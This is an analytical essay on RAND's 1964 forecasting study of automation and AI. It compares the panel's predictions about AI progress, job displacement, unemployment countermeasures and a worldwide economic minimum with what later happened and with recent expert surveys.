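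Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". He wrote it in 1960, though many writers date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book. Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that it sounds bolder out of context than it was. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as handling rough terrain, solving unusual problems and dealing with others face to face.

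This defence is only partly convincing. People would have a comparative advantage, meaning they would be relatively better at some tasks than at others, even if machines did every task better. Simon explicitly separated what machines could do technologically from what it would be profitable to use them for. His technological claim was that they could do everything, which they plainly could not by 1980.

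Muehlhauser is more persuasive about a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The reporter also got the mathematician Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a robot could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

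Even without the doubtful quotations, Muehlhauser finds a peak of over-optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Minsky wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

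The 1964 panels fit this picture only on the IQ-test item, and on the broader question they were far more cautious than Good or Minsky. Their caution matters because historians know the period's expectations mostly from individual statements bold enough to be remembered. About 70% of the forecasts in one collection Muehlhauser examined come from three groups, including the first generation of AI scientists. The RAND respondents included engineers, economists and physicists with no AI project to promote, which may have made them more cautious but also less well informed.

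The earliest survey of experts on human-level AI that Muehlhauser knew of dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Firschein et al. (1973), who ran a Delphi study of AI specialists, wrote that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. RAND had asked its question about the most significant intelligence on earth about nine years before the 1972 survey. The question was vaguer, but the answers suggest that many experts had doubts well before the field's disappointments of the 1970s.

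### The same problem in recent surveys

The wording of a question still has a large effect on when experts expect advanced AI. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

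Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to reflect a difference between the two groups. This is much better evidence of a wording effect than the 1964 study provides. The Automation panel's membership changed between rounds, and its two questions described different events, so a respondent could consistently answer "never" to one and 1990 to the other.

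The reason for such a large gap is unclear. Before dating full automation, the researchers had to date the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of practical obstacles. The word "automation" may also have led some of them to picture employers actually replacing their staff, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work. Both dates are also unstable, since a similar survey a year earlier had put high-level machine intelligence at about 2060 and full automation at 2164.

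## What did the study expect automation to do to jobs and society?

The Automation panel's published results include one dated forecast about job losses, which was for the automation of office work and services, "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force". The forecast's median date was about 1975, judging by its place on the chart between events dated 1974 and 1976.

The "current work force" could mean all workers or only those in offices and services, and a displaced worker could be someone without a job or someone who had moved to a different one. The United States had a labour force of about 73 million in 1964, so a quarter of all workers would be about 18 million people. Clerical and service workers together numbered about 20 million, and machines would have had to replace nearly all of them within eleven years. At least some panellists therefore probably had the narrower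 group in mind.

Neither version matches the employment figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of Americans with jobs rose from about 69 million in 1964 to 86 million in 1975, and the number of clerical workers rose from about 11 million to 15 million. Unemployment averaged 8.5% in 1975, the highest rate since before the Second World War, but this was during a recession that followed a sharp rise in oil prices. By 1979 it was back below 6%, although firms had kept buying computers.

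If "displaced" only meant that people had to change jobs, the forecast is much harder to test, because the Bureau did not survey displaced workers until January 1984. That survey found that 11.5 million adults, roughly a tenth of the workforce, had lost jobs in the previous five years through plant closures and cutbacks of every kind. The period included two recessions, and many of the lost jobs were in factories, so office automation can have caused only part of the losses.

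Porter (1987), in *A Two‐Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, explains why computers don't necessarily reduce office employment. They let fewer people do a given amount of work, but they also make information easier to handle, so organisations handle more of it. If a clerk can produce a report in one hour instead of eight, but managers ask for eight times as many reports, the office needs as many clerks as before. The 1964 forecast seems to have allowed for the first effect but not the second. Porter also used a Delphi exercise, and forecast modest declines in office work.

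### How worried was the panel?

Almost all the respondents thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals. Most thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption, or at least treat it once it began.

The questions may have encouraged this gloomy view. In the second round, the organisers pointed out that some industries had recently raised productivity while cutting staff, then asked whether the drive towards automation was likely to cause "revolutionary" social upheavals. They also asked how the country could reduce the impact of the unemployment "thereby produced", which assumed that automation would cause some. Only ten people answered that round, so if the published figure of a third comes from it, that figure represents three or four people.

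The same questionnaire asked the panel to estimate when unemployment from automation would cause a "social explosion" and when laws against automation would be passed. The final results include neither item.

One respondent rejected the idea, saying that "there is no relation between level of technology and level of employment" and that technology was changing no faster than it had over the previous hundred years. The first claim has held up well for total employment. The United States now has more than twice as many jobs as in 1964, with far more automation. But "no relation" is too strong, since technology affects who has work even when it doesn't reduce the total. About 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, against about 89% in recent years, and many economists think the loss of factory jobs to machines and imports is part of the reason.

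### The ten countermeasures

The panellists proposed ten measures against unemployment and rated how effective and desirable each was and how likely it was to be put into practice. Gordon and Helmer published the average ratings.

| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating new types of employment | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
| Retraining people who lose jobs to automation | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
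| All-out vocational training | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Education for better enjoyment of leisure | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, including parts of the US | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Two compulsory years of education after high school | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Shortening the working week by 20% | Minor to moderate | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high |
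| Massive public works, like those of the 1930s | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| Lowering the retirement age by five years | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| Laws protecting household and service jobs from automation | Nil to minor | Negative | Minor |

These ratings only modestly support the majority's confidence. The panel rated just one measure, creating new types of employment, as more than moderately effective, and it is closer to a description of the desired result than a policy.

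Gordon and Helmer noted that the three sets of ratings were highly correlated. Scoring each rating from 0 to 3 gives a correlation of about 0.8 between desirability and probability, and a weaker one between effectiveness and probability. Without the law protecting service jobs, which ranked last on all three ratings, the weaker correlation nearly disappears, while the one between desirability and probability is still about 0.6. These figures are rough because the published averages are coarse, but they suggest that the panellists' probability ratings followed what they wanted more closely than what they thought would work. This could be wishful thinking, or it could be a reasonable judgement about politics, since governments often adopt popular measures that do little good.

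The predictions have a mixed record. Retraining, the only measure the panel rated as highly probable, had been federal policy since 1962. The 20% cut in the working week has not happened, and the standard full-time week is still 40 hours. Congress moved in the opposite direction on retirement, voting in 1983 to raise the age for a full state pension gradually from 65 to 67.

### The authors' own warning

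Gordon and Helmer went further than the panel in their editorial comments. They wrote that they had not anticipated the idea of serious upheavals from automation, and they based a warning on it under the heading "Social reorganization".

RAND's 1964 Long-Range Forecasting Study argued that automated teaching would give more people technical skills, but that an automated economy would need only the most able people to run it. Robots would probably take over many services, especially menial ones. Much of the population might then have no suitable work, even though the economy could produce plenty for everyone. Earning a living might become a privilege instead of a necessity, and life might become "economically useless" for a majority. The study suggested that "profoundly revolutionary measures" might be needed to preserve a democratic society, and that people might have to invent new leisure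 activities to give their lives meaning.

Gordon and Helmer presented this as a danger implied by the respondents' opinions, and said they did not mean to prophesy doom. But most of the panel had expected countermeasures to work. The two also suggested that services might have to be protected from automation and given social status, although the panel had rated a law of that kind undesirable and almost useless. The passage is therefore better evidence of Gordon and Helmer's fears than of the panel's forecasts.

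The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only the most able people would be needed. It assumes that the amount of work is more or less fixed, so once machines do most of it, little is left for ordinary people. But since 1964, people have spent much of their extra income on things such as health care, restaurant meals and child care, which still take a lot of human labour. The argument would be stronger if machines could do those jobs too, and more cheaply.

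### The automation debate of the 1960s

Many Americans shared these fears. Francis Sayre, the dean of Washington Cathedral, said automation worried him more than nuclear war, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). Isaac Asimov, one of the study's respondents, published his own predictions for 2014 the same year as the study. According to Scientific American, he expected that machines would take most jobs, people would suffer from a "disease of boredom", and the lucky few who did creative work would form an elite.

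Other writers at RAND were also concerned. The mathematician Richard Bellman expected people to move from routine occupations into personal and professional services. His *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion* (1964) urged the country to face the problem at once instead of hoping it would solve itself. *On the explosion of automation* (1964), another RAND paper, predicted that many industrial jobs would disappear and called for retraining.

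In March 1964 a group of economists, scientists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, so jobs would no longer be a good way to distribute income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

Congress set up a national commission on automation later that year. By the time it reported in early 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4%, helped by a large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. The commission concluded that automation influenced which people lost their jobs, but that weak demand had been the main cause of the high unemployment of the preceding years. It still recommended a minimum family income, two years of free education after high school, and public jobs for people who could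 not find work.

The panel answered its questionnaires when unemployment was about 5.5%, and some members may have mistaken a temporary shortage of demand for a lasting effect of machines. Helmer, at least, soon sounded less worried. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) told a conference in Tokyo that highly intelligent machines would probably work alongside scientists and engineers by 2000, but did not mention mass unemployment. In 1982, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied automation's potential to displace workers and reported that opinions still differed.

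### A guaranteed minimum for the world

The panel also forecast international agreements that would guarantee "certain economic minima" to the world's population, made possible by high production from automation. The median date was 2024, with a quartile range of 2018 to 2100.

No such agreements exist. The closest is probably a 1966 United Nations covenant, joined by more than 170 countries, which recognises everyone's right to an adequate standard of living. But it requires governments only to work towards this right as far as their resources allow, and it provides no money. In 2012 the members of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, made a non-binding recommendation that every country guarantee its residents basic income security and health care. The agency estimates that almost half of the world's people still have no social protection.

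Bauman treats the forecast as one of a worldwide universal income, and mentions that a few nations have experimented with basic incomes. These trials fall short of what the panel described, which was agreements between countries to guarantee an economic minimum throughout the world. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Finland used ordinary public funds to pay 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. Even a permanent basic income in Finland would not fulfil the forecast, because it would cover only one country. The agreements would not have to involve cash, since a guarantee of food, housing and medical care could also count as an economic minimum.

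Gordon and Helmer seem to have been unsure that automation would make it affordable to guarantee everyone the necessities of life. In their sketch of 2100, agreements provide these necessities, but the abundance comes from new sources of energy and raw materials. They also suggested that the agreements could remove some of the pressures that lead to war.

### Has the warning come true?

Automation has not made most people economically useless. Bauman writes that robots have eliminated some jobs, but about 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had jobs in 2025. The share was below 70% in 1964, mainly because far fewer women did paid work.

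Employment figures can still miss some of the damage, since people who lose an office job and take a worse-paid one don't count as unemployed. Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also unreliable, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the counts miss companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off.

High employment in 2025 is also weak evidence of what will happen later, because AI can now do much of the office work the panel had in mind and is still improving.

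Gordon and Helmer wrote only that the outcome they warned of "may" follow, and they gave no date, so employment figures from any one year can't prove them wrong. Their warning also depended on robots taking over many menial services, and robots that can do general housework are only just reaching customers. A long fall in the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs, while output kept rising, would be much stronger evidence for the warning than a bad month or a list of layoffs.
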